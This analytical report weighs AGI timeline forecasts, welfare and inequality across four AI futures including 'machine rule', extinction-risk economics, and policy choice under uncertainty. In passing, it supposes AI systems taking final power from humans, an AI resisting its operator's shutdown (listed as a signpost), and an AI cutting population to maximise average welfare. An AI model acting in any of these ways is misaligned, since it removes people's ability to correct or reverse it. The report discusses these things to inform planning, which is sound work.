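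The mistake would affect anything based on the 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If all progress short of rapid counts as slow, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, while a 4% chance gives 2.3%.

### How far apart AGI timelines are

AI experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently.

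The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

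The median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which has a probability of 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%, with about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. They also forecast the panel's agreement, not AGI itself, although the gap between the two should be smaller with a definition this concrete.

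Some heads of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), though in December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, has published the detailed forecast with the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It also forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately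 slows development by much.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by the research organisation METR. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that speed a probability below 4% for November 2026. Several simple extrapolations they tried put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

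The update deserves attention, but it rests largely on one uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. The forecast shifted a lot in three months and could shift back. It also assumes no slowdown, which is doubtful because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026.

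Recent results give some reason to distrust the slower forecasts. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter there points out that the model solved five of the 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks.

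Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most, including his own, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

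This is a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, but a weaker reason to adopt the leaders' dates. Underestimating benchmark scores over 18 months does not prove that a forecaster's date for AI that can do every office job is twenty years too late, because the last few abilities may be the hardest to automate. A delay of up to a year on a six-month forecast is also weak evidence of how late a three-year forecast will be.

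### What the disagreement does to the tree

Timelines can be included by first asking whether AGI arrives by 2050. If it does, the rest of the tree stays the same. If it does not, the example assumes that people keep control and that a mass die-off has a probability of 0.02. Redistributive socialism gets 0.05 of the remaining probability, because machines would probably produce too little for most people to live on. These numbers are also invented, except for the panel's 0.40 for AGI by 2050.

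| | Panel's timeline | Short timeline | Panel's timeline, more worried about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Loss of control if AGI arrives | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Continuation** | 0.741 | 0.480 | 0.673 |
| **Redistributive socialism** | 0.151 | 0.291 | 0.105 |
| **Mass die-off** | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| **Machine rule** | 0.040 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

A shorter timeline roughly doubles the weights of redistributive socialism, a mass die-off and machine rule, with all of the increase coming from continuation. So people who expect AGI soon have more reason to prepare for both good and bad outcomes. The effect depends heavily on the date. For 2100 instead of 2050, the panel's probability of AGI rises to about 0.80. With the other numbers unchanged, the weight of machine rule is then 0.080, close to the 0.095 in the middle column.

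The middle column probably understates the risk of a short timeline because it keeps the chance of losing control at 0.2 however soon AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because governments and the public have less time to adapt. Combining the short timeline with a 0.5 chance of losing control gives probabilities of 0.317 for continuation, 0.262 for a mass die-off and 0.238 for machine rule.

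The people in the last two columns assign machine rule almost the same probability, but for different reasons. The first expects AGI soon and is fairly confident that people can control it, while the second expects it later and lacks that confidence. They could agree on how much precaution to take today, but the same news would affect them differently. Proof that AI systems reliably accept correction would greatly reduce the second person's worry about machine rule, while a long stall in AI progress would matter more to the first.

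## Comparing welfare and inequality across the scenarios

To decide how much to spend on avoiding a scenario, planners need to consider both its weight and how well people would live in it. Average income is a poor guide to how well people would live, because a few owners may receive most of the income and because the average leaves out people who have died. Both problems are easy to see in a hypothetical society of 100 people with an average income of 1 before AI.

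### Measuring inequality

Suppose continuation raises this society's output to 500. Ten owners get 40 each, and the other ninety people share the remaining 100, or 1.11 each. Average income is 5, but nine people in ten receive less than a quarter of that.

The best-known measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random (possibly the same person twice), divided by twice the average income. Here the average gap is 7 and twice the average income is 10, so the coefficient is 0.7. South Africa, one of the most unequal countries on record, has a coefficient of about 0.63.

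In 1970, the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure of how much welfare is lost to inequality, which the Gini coefficient does not show. It starts from the equally distributed equivalent income, the income that would give the same total welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Atkinson's index is the proportion by which this falls short of the average income. Aaberge (2017) credits Atkinson's paper with changing how economists think about inequality, though Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.

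The result depends on how quickly extra income loses value, described here by a single number, the curvature ε. If ε is 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to an owner as to anyone else. If ε is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount of welfare. The equivalent income is then the geometric mean of all incomes, which here is 40^0.1 × 1.11^0.9, or 1.59. For any other ε, it is the average of y^(1−ε) across all incomes y, raised to the power 1/(1−ε).

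| Curvature | Equivalent income | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.75 |

*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) compares this aversion to inequality with aversion to risk. Someone about to be born into a random place in this society has a 10% chance of 40 and a 90% chance of 1.11. With a curvature of 1, that gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed income of 1.59.

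### The same society in four scenarios

To compare total welfare, we also need an income at which life is neutral, meaning no better or worse than not living. Suppose this is 0.25 and curvature is 1, so a person with income y has a welfare of ln(y/0.25). An owner with 40 then has 36 times the income of someone with 1.11, but only 3.4 times the welfare. These are the results for a single year, with invented incomes:

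| | Output | Who gets what | Average income | Gini | Equivalent income | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 500 | Ten people get 40, ninety get 1.11 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.59 | 185 |
| Redistributive socialism | 400 | Everyone gets 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 277 |
| Mass die-off | 200 | Fifty survivors get 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 139 |
| Machine rule | 200 | Everyone gets 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 208 |

Redistributive socialism produces a fifth less than continuation but yields much higher total welfare. An output of 159, shared equally, would match the welfare that continuation gets from 500. On this measure, redistribution would have to cut output by more than about two-thirds to leave total welfare lower than under continuation, so opponents who say it shrinks the economy may be right but would need to show a loss that large.

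Continuation could slowly overtake redistributive socialism. If sharing cut annual growth from 5% to 3%, output after about sixty years would be less than a third of what it would have been without sharing. Continuation would then be ahead, provided that the majority's income had grown as fast as the owners'.

### How averages hide the dead

The mass die-off and redistributive socialism have the same average income, Gini coefficient and equivalent income, although half the population is dead in the die-off. This is because all three are calculated only for the survivors. Total welfare differs between the two scenarios because the dead no longer add to it.

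However, total welfare would also have been 139 before AI if everyone had earned exactly 1. By this arithmetic, killing half the population would do no harm if it made the survivors four times as rich. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the calculation leaves out the victims' pain and the survivors' grief. Part of the problem is that setting the neutral income at 0.25 puts a very low value on life. A year of life at the old average income is then worth only about 1.4 years of that income.

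### Well-fed subjects and poor citizens

Machine rule has a higher total than continuation, 208 against 185, because most people have almost twice as much to spend. None of these measures reflects that people have permanently lost control of their society.

Someone who values keeping control could try to measure that value in income. A person in continuation's majority would have an income of 1.11 under continuation and 2 under machine rule. That person should prefer continuation if keeping control is worth more to them than 44% of their income under machine rule. Any such valuation is hard to defend, though, because people who have always been able to vote out a government may have little idea how much losing that power would affect them.

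Security of income is easier to quantify. If the rulers have a 2% chance each year of stopping the payments, the chance that they stop them within thirty years is about 45%. A comparison based on one year's income leaves out this risk. A human government that pays everyone's income and can no longer be removed poses the same risk, so redistributive socialism deserves the same scrutiny.

It is better to report power separately, as Globaia does on its map of AI futures, than to hide it inside an income figure.

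### Which rankings survive other assumptions

The curvature and the neutral income are both disputable, so the next table varies them and holds incomes fixed. Totals in different rows use different scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Curvature | Neutral income | Continuation | Redistributive socialism | Mass die-off | Machine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 475 | 375 | 188 | 175 |
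| 0.5 | 0.25 | 216 | 300 | 150 | 183 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 185 | 277 | 139 | 208 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 319 | 375 | 188 | 350 |
| 1 | 1 | 46 | 139 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 646 | 738 | 369 | 668 |

Redistributive socialism always beats machine rule and the mass die-off, because everyone gets 4 and nobody dies. It also beats continuation unless curvature is below about 0.16. At a curvature that low, an extra dollar would be worth more than half as much to an owner as to someone with a thirty-sixth of the owner's income. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a curvature above 1, in line with most estimates of how people treat risk.

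The ranking of continuation and machine rule is less certain. Machine rule ranks higher only if curvature is above about 0.7, and a slightly larger payment to the majority under continuation would reverse that ranking.

The mass die-off usually ranks last, but it ranks above continuation if the neutral income is above 0.63. Life on the old average income would then be only slightly better than no life at all, which seems far too gloomy. The last row instead assumes a very low neutral income, roughly matching the value of life that the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's consumption. With a curvature of 1, that implies a neutral income of only 0.25% of the average, about $100 a year. Nobody could live on that, but the result for mass death is more sensible. The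 society's total before AI would have been about 600, so a die-off that left 369 would be a disaster however rich the survivors became.

### Deaths and people who are never born

Adding up everyone's welfare is one of several ways to compare populations of different sizes. It treats a death as the loss of all the welfare the person would have had, and treats a missing birth the same way. A world with more people can therefore be better even if each person is worse off. With a neutral income of 0.25, about 7,100 people living on 0.26 each would have a higher total than our hundred people on 4, though their lives would be barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

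The average view avoids that conclusion because it depends only on welfare per person. But it ranks the mass die-off equal to redistributive socialism and above both continuation and machine rule. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI system told to maximise average welfare might reduce the population by anything from birth control to killing. One way to fix this is to average over everyone who was alive at the start and count the dead as zero. This halves the die-off's average, from 2.77 to 1.39, and puts it last.

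On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The fifty deaths therefore count in full, but people who are never born have lost nothing. Suppose nine more generations of a hundred would have followed our hundred people. If everyone dies now, the loss is a thousand lives on the total view and a hundred on the person-affecting view. The two views may give the same verdict on a die-off that leaves plenty of survivors to have children, and still give very different verdicts on extinction.

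They also lead to very different attitudes to risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. On these assumptions, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But when he allows for research that makes AI safer over time, a delay is often better, though usually one of less than ten years.

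The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and notes his earlier finding that counting them can justify even a very long delay if it reduces the risk of extinction. The 97% figure shows how much people alive today could gain, but it depends on the assumptions that AI would cure ageing and that only they matter.

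### If AI systems have welfare too

The totals so far include only humans. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy or suffer, but some philosophers take the possibility seriously, and including AI welfare could change the ranking.

In the example, machine rule is 69 points behind redistributive socialism. If it included 34 AI systems, each as well off as a person with an income of 2, their welfare would close the gap. An economy run by machines could contain millions of AI systems for every person, so their welfare might outweigh human welfare. If these systems suffered, machine rule could easily become the worst of the four scenarios.

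Citizens under redistributive socialism would also live on the work of AI systems. If 70 of those systems each had a welfare of −1, the scenario's total welfare would fall just below that of machine rule. The ranking therefore depends on how many systems with feelings each scenario contains and how they are treated. On the average view, contented machines would raise the score only if they were better off than the humans. A person-affecting view gives no reason to create happy machines for their own sake, but it does give a reason to treat any existing machines well.

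These numbers are far too speculative to justify giving up human control. Even someone who cares about AI welfare should hesitate, because humans who kept control could treat AI systems better as they learned more, while a mistaken handover would be permanent.

### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Jones asks when a society should accept a risk of extinction for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached. Another year of AI use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). A year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, and this value rises as people grow richer.

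With a curvature of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to increase 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the chance of extinction has reached 4%. With a curvature of 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, when that chance is 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, a year of life is already worth too much to justify the risk, and society should not start. Jones made up both annual risks for illustration.

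A second version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept for three possible prizes:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

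When curvature is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is worth only a little more than a comfortable life. Jones (2025) remarks in his lecture slides that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Longer lives are worth much more than extra consumption because they do not lose value in the same way. Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk falls if AI only makes people richer, because more generations are at stake. It rises above 90% in one of Jones's cases where AI also halves the death rate, because all those generations would live longer.

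Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which AI takes over and raises growth from 1.75% to 30%, and they find much smaller acceptable risks than Jones does once curvature is well above 1. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% at a curvature of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.) The smallest figures are much less solid than they look, because they also depend on the level of consumption at which life has no value. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If it were four times that level, as in the 100-person example, the same formula would give 33% at a curvature of 1.5 and 14% at 2.

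Jones points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By his formula, with a curvature of 2, someone with average consumption would accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year for 10% growth, compared with 4% for someone with half the average and 0.8% for someone with twice the average. People in poor countries might therefore want faster AI development than people in rich ones.

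But this assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which does not happen in continuation. Take the 100-person society again, with everyone starting on an income of 1, a curvature of 1 and Jones's value of life. In a one-time gamble with continuation as the prize, each of the ninety should accept a risk of no more than 1.7%, while a future owner should accept up to 38%. Future owners thus have much more reason to gamble than the ninety, whose lives are also at stake. If the prize were redistributive socialism, everyone should accept up to 19%. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads, who may be unusually willing to take risks, could end up making the decision for everyone.

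Jones's model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the model implies. The model also leaves out the option of paying to make AI safer. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

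### The four scenarios side by side

Any comparison needs a separate row for inequality between countries, because a country can share its income equally among its own citizens while people elsewhere have nothing. Suppose the hundred people with incomes of 4 live in two countries of fifty. One country owns all the machines and pays each of its citizens 7.5, while people in the other have 0.5 each. The average is still 4, and there is no inequality within either country. But the Gini coefficient for all hundred people rises from 0 to 0.44, and total welfare falls from 277 to 205, slightly below the total for machine rule. Anyone who recommends redistributive socialism because of its high total should therefore say whether the payments cross borders.

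Reversibility matters because it determines whether people can correct a mistake in any of the other rows. A majority that still holds power can change who owns the machines. A government can cancel a guaranteed income just as easily, so reversibility is also a weakness of redistributive socialism.

The table's entries for survival follow mostly from how the scenarios are defined, and so do its entries for power and reversibility under machine rule. The entries for income and inequality are judgements.

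| | Continuation | Redistributive socialism | Mass die-off | Machine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | High if AI advances, but most people may get far less than the average | High, though perhaps lower than under continuation | Low if the disaster destroys machines, possibly high for survivors if it does not | Whatever the rulers allow or people can still earn |
| Inequality within countries | Very high if machines replace most workers | Low or moderate, depending on the size of the guaranteed share | Could rise or fall, and may fall only because poor people died | Possibly low among humans, but enormous between humans and machines |
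| Inequality between countries | Likely to rise if cheap labour loses its value | High unless payments cross borders | Depends on where the disaster strikes | Depends on whether the rulers treat countries alike |
| Survival | Most people live, but slow neglect could kill many | Most people live | At least a tenth of humanity dies within about five years | Most people live for as long as the rulers permit it |
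| Political power | Humans hold it, though perhaps only a few of them | Humans hold it, and whoever controls the payments has a great deal | Unclear, and survivors may be too weak to resist a takeover | AI systems have the final say |
| Reversibility | Possible while the majority has votes or bargaining power | Easy to reverse, for better or worse | Deaths are permanent, but survivors may rebuild | People cannot reverse it |

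## Choosing policies when the scenario is unknown

Planners usually test a policy by asking how well it would work in each scenario. That is hard to do with continuation, redistributive socialism, mass die-off and machine rule, because policy affects which of them happens. For example, a government cannot test a generous guaranteed income under continuation, because if most people came to live on that income, the scenario would no longer be continuation.

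Laws that keep AI systems under human control raise the same problem. They have failed by definition in the machine rule scenario, so testing them against it would make them look worthless, even though they might be what prevents machine rule. Shell had less of this problem in 1972 because it could not decide how much oil Saudi Arabia pumped.

### Separating circumstances from choices

Whether something counts as a circumstance or a choice depends on who is choosing. One of the nine factors behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. A small country can treat that agreement as a circumstance, but the American government partly chooses whether it happens. The centre left large job losses out of the nine factors because they result mainly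 from how well AI can work on its own. By the same reasoning, the four futures in this report are results and do not belong among the circumstances used to test a policy.

Some planners use "backcasting", in which they start from a desirable future and work back to the policies that could lead to it. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a June 2024 workshop where 12 participants, including two former members of Congress, imagined themselves in 2045 in a world that AI had helped to flourish. They then described what people must have done between 2025 and 2030 to get there. Backcasting can produce ideas for policies, but because it assumes success, it cannot show what downsides a policy would have if events went another way.

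To compare policies, planners need uncertainties that the government cannot settle by choosing a policy. A simple version has three:

- AI stalls before it can do most human work.
- AI becomes capable, and ordinary precautions are enough to control it.
- AI becomes capable but is hard to control, so people keep control only if they invest heavily in safety, and perhaps not even then.

"Hard to control" has to refer to how hard the technical problem is before anyone spends money on it. Otherwise successful safety research would change which circumstance the world is in, and the original difficulty would return.

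If AI stalls, the result is probably continuation. If it is capable and controllable, transfers can determine whether the result is continuation or redistributive socialism. If it is hard to control, machine rule and a mass die-off become much more likely, but good policy could still prevent them.

### Comparing regrets

Suppose a government can wait, spend its whole AI budget on preparing a system of transfers, spend it all on safety, or split it between the two. The invented scores below measure how well society does after paying for the policy. The numbers in brackets are regrets, meaning how far each score falls short of the best in its column.

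| | AI stalls | Capable and controllable | Capable and hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (6) | 0 (7) | 7 |
| Prepare transfers | 9 (1) | 10 (0) | 1 (6) | 6 |
| Invest in safety | 9 (1) | 5 (5) | 7 (0) | 5 |
| Split the budget | 9 (1) | 9 (1) | 5 (2) | 2 |

Waiting is best if AI stalls, because the government saves its money. Preparing transfers is best if AI replaces workers and stays under control, but it does little for people who lose control of AI. Splitting the budget comes close to the best policy in every scenario, though it is never the best itself. Its largest regret, the furthest it falls short of the best policy in any scenario, is smaller than that of any other option. The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest such shortfall in 1951, and the rule is now known as minimax regret.

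A more pessimistic government might compare policies only by the lowest score each could get. It would then rate splitting as highly as investing in safety, because the lowest score for each is 5.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which policy is recommended. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI, which would score 5 if AI stalled, 16 if it were controllable and 0 if it were hard to control. Every other policy's regret in the middle column then rises by 6, because the best score there rises from 10 to 16. The largest regret becomes 7 for splitting and for the subsidy, but stays at 6 for transfers. The rule therefore recommends transfers, although the scores for transfers and splitting have not changed. Planners who use the rule should check whether adding or removing options changes its recommendation.

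### When probabilities change the choice

The regrets are not weighted by how likely each circumstance is, so a government almost certain that AI would stall could reasonably object to paying for protection it would probably never need.

Waiting scores 1 point higher than splitting the budget if AI stalls and 5 points lower if it does not. If p is the probability of a stall, waiting has the better average score only when p is greater than 5 × (1 − p), or above five-sixths (about 83%). People who disagree about how hard AI would be to control can agree on this figure, because without a stall waiting scores 5 points lower whether control is hard or easy. If p is above seven-eighths, waiting beats all three other policies, however the remaining probability is divided.

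Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply about a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050, and about an 80% chance that it will not have arrived by 2039. Given these scores, neither chance is quite high enough to justify waiting. A late arrival would also not mean that AI progress had stalled, and AI that fell short of the panel's strict definition of AGI could still replace many workers.

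The other three policies all score 9 if AI stalls, so the choice between them depends only on what happens if it does not. Transfers are best if the chance that capable AI is hard to control is below one in five, safety is best if that chance is above two in three, and splitting is best in between. With probabilities of 60% for a stall, 30% for controllable AI and 10% for AI that is hard to control, splitting averages 8.6, transfers 8.5, safety 7.6 and waiting 7.2.

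The government therefore doesn't need precise probabilities, such as those in the earlier probability tree, to reject waiting. It does need better probabilities to choose between splitting and transfers, but choosing the wrong one would do little harm on average.

### Testing policies over thousands of cases

Three circumstances and one set of scores are too few for a real decision. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND extended the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and the method became known as robust decision making. It has four main steps:

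1. Planners list the policies they are considering and a plausible range for each uncertain quantity.
2. A computer model estimates how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities.
3. The planners look for the combinations in which a promising policy does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. They change the policy to deal with that weakness, then run the cases again.

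The aim is to choose a policy that does reasonably well across most scenarios, even if another would do better in the most likely one. RAND has used this method with water agencies in the American West, where nobody knows how much rain will fall in 2050.

The small table can illustrate the third step, which is often the most informative. Splitting the budget scores 5 when AI is hard to control, which assumes that half the safety money achieves most of what the full amount would. But safety research might need a large minimum effort before it helps at all. If splitting scored 1 instead of 5, its largest regret would be 6, and investing everything in safety would win with a largest regret of 5. Splitting stops winning when its score drops to 2. The government should therefore find out how much a half-funded safety programme could achieve, which may be easier to study than the probability of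 machine rule.

Robust decision making needs a model that connects policies to results. Water planners can base theirs on records of rainfall and rivers, but there is no comparable record of societies losing control to AI, and running a poor model ten thousand times does not add evidence. The method is still useful for finding which assumptions a recommendation depends on, and it is probably more reliable for taxes and pensions than for the most serious risks.

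### The IMF's exercise of December 2025

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, has tried a less mathematical version. In December 2025 it held a scenario exercise with around 50 people, including IMF staff, outside economists and AI specialists. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) wrote up the exercise the following April in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

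Both scenarios assumed that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years and be able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of AI companies, knowing that it was much faster than the median economic forecast, because they wanted to prepare for events outside normal experience. The scenarios differed in how quickly AI spread:

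- In "baseline diffusion", regulation, job protection, public resistance and shortages of infrastructure slow adoption. Investors lose confidence in 2027, when the returns from AI disappoint them.
- In "runaway diffusion", companies adopt AI quickly with few restrictions, robots build more robots, and some firms have hardly any employees.

Participants worked in six small groups, first discussing what would happen if governments left their policies unchanged, and then how governments might respond. That order helps separate circumstances from choices, but not completely, because strict regulation helps slow AI in the baseline.

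The participants expected falling employment and wages to reduce revenue from taxes on workers. Countries that mainly buy AI services would suffer most, and higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend taxing economic rents and individuals' capital income in either scenario, and avoiding blunt taxes on robots. Korinek and Lockwood give similar advice, but the two sources are not fully independent because Korinek helped to organise the workshop.

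Safety nets would come under pressure at the same time. Unemployment insurance usually depends on a person's work record, so it does little for someone who can't find a first job. The participants wanted payments that governments could expand quickly and that depended less on formal employment, and they saw a universal basic income as a possibility in extreme cases. People would most need these payments in the runaway scenario, which would also leave many governments less able to afford them. Setting up a payment system early is therefore worthwhile, even if the payments start small.

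They also expected inequality between countries to grow. Rich countries, above all the United States, would gain most because they have better infrastructure, more skilled workers and easier access to finance. Poorer countries would also grow, but less, and cheap robots could draw factories back to rich countries. Migration might not help much, because rich countries would need fewer foreign workers. However, rich countries may face stronger political resistance to AI because they have more workers whose jobs it can do.

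These conclusions come from a discussion, and nobody scored the policies or estimated how much revenue each country would lose. Five years is also too short to show whether fortunes keep growing over generations or whether people gradually hand their decisions to machines.

The two scenarios leave out even more by both assuming that AI keeps advancing and stays under human control. That puts them in the middle column of the payoff table, where transfers are always the best policy. An exercise confined to that column can help a finance ministry design transfers and taxes, but not decide how much to spend on safety instead or whether to wait.

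### Signposts: forecasts attached to scenarios

A government that splits its budget can reallocate it later if it learns which way events are heading. To learn this, it needs signposts, which are observable events or figures more likely under one scenario than under the others.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose attaching a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each long-term scenario. Each question must pass their "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI become dangerous?" fails the test because people could argue about the answer indefinitely.

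Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. The growth question was a weak signpost because growth that fast was unlikely in any scenario. If it had a 5% chance under "Triumphant China" and a 1% chance otherwise, a "no" would lower that scenario's weight only from 25% to about 24%.

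A good signpost is much more likely under some scenarios than others. Suppose redistributive socialism has a weight of 15%, and a large country has a 60% chance of starting a substantial universal payment by 2030 if the world is heading that way and a 10% chance if it is not. The weight rises to 51% if the payment starts by 2030 and falls to 7% if it does not.

These questions could serve as two signposts for each of the four scenarios:

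| Scenario | By the end of 2030, will this have happened? | Why it would be a signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together invested less in 2029 than in 2026 | AI may be stalling |
| Continuation | The top US federal tax rate on long-term capital gains, without surtaxes, has stayed at 20% or below throughout | Owners are keeping most of their gains |
| Redistributive socialism | A G7 country pays every adult an unconditional income of at least a tenth of its median wage | People have a right to income without work |
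| Redistributive socialism | A public fund that pays dividends to all US citizens owns at least 5% of OpenAI or Anthropic | Citizens have a claim on AI profits |
| Mass die-off | The World Health Organization has attributed at least 1,000 deaths to a deliberately released disease | Attackers can overcome the practical obstacles |
| Mass die-off | The United States or China has formally withdrawn its 2024 commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A false alarm could more easily start a war |
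| Machine rule | A national law lets AI systems own property in their own name | Machines can build up economic power |
| Machine rule | A government has confirmed that an AI system resisted its operator's attempts to shut it down for at least 30 days | People may be losing the ability to reverse decisions |

A falling labour share is not among the signposts because it would be likely under both continuation and redistributive socialism, so it would hardly help to tell them apart. The signposts for mass die-off and machine rule are rare events, so their absence by 2030 would be only slightly reassuring. Forecasts help most with these events. If good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a deliberate epidemic from 1% to 5%, a government could act before anyone died.

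Precise questions also make it harder for people to see what they expect. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that someone who has imagined a scenario tends to find evidence for it everywhere, and that experts are poor at recognising which current events will matter. A varied set of questions reduces the damage from any bad one. But someone still has to judge how strongly each answer points to a particular scenario, and nobody can score that judgement until the scenario's date arrives. Scoblic and Tetlock also say even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so planners would have to keep writing new questions.

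RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned the proposal into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into driving forces, then observable signals, then forecasting questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful to decision-makers, and use the forecasts to revise the scenarios.

The payoff table shows why signposts should be selected for usefulness. With the 60%, 30% and 10% chances used above, a government that knew its circumstance in advance would score 9.7 on average, against 8.6 for splitting, so even perfect information would be worth only 1.1 points. A signpost that lowered the estimated chance of a stall from 60% to 50% would be worth nothing by itself if the other two chances rose in proportion, because splitting would still be best. Good evidence that AI systems reliably accept correction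 could be worth more, since it might lower the estimated chance that capable AI is hard to control from one in four to below one in five, and so make transfers the better choice.

### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Few experiments have tested whether scenario exercises improve people's decisions. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure of their estimates. But the study had no control group, so thinking about the questions again might have had the same effect.

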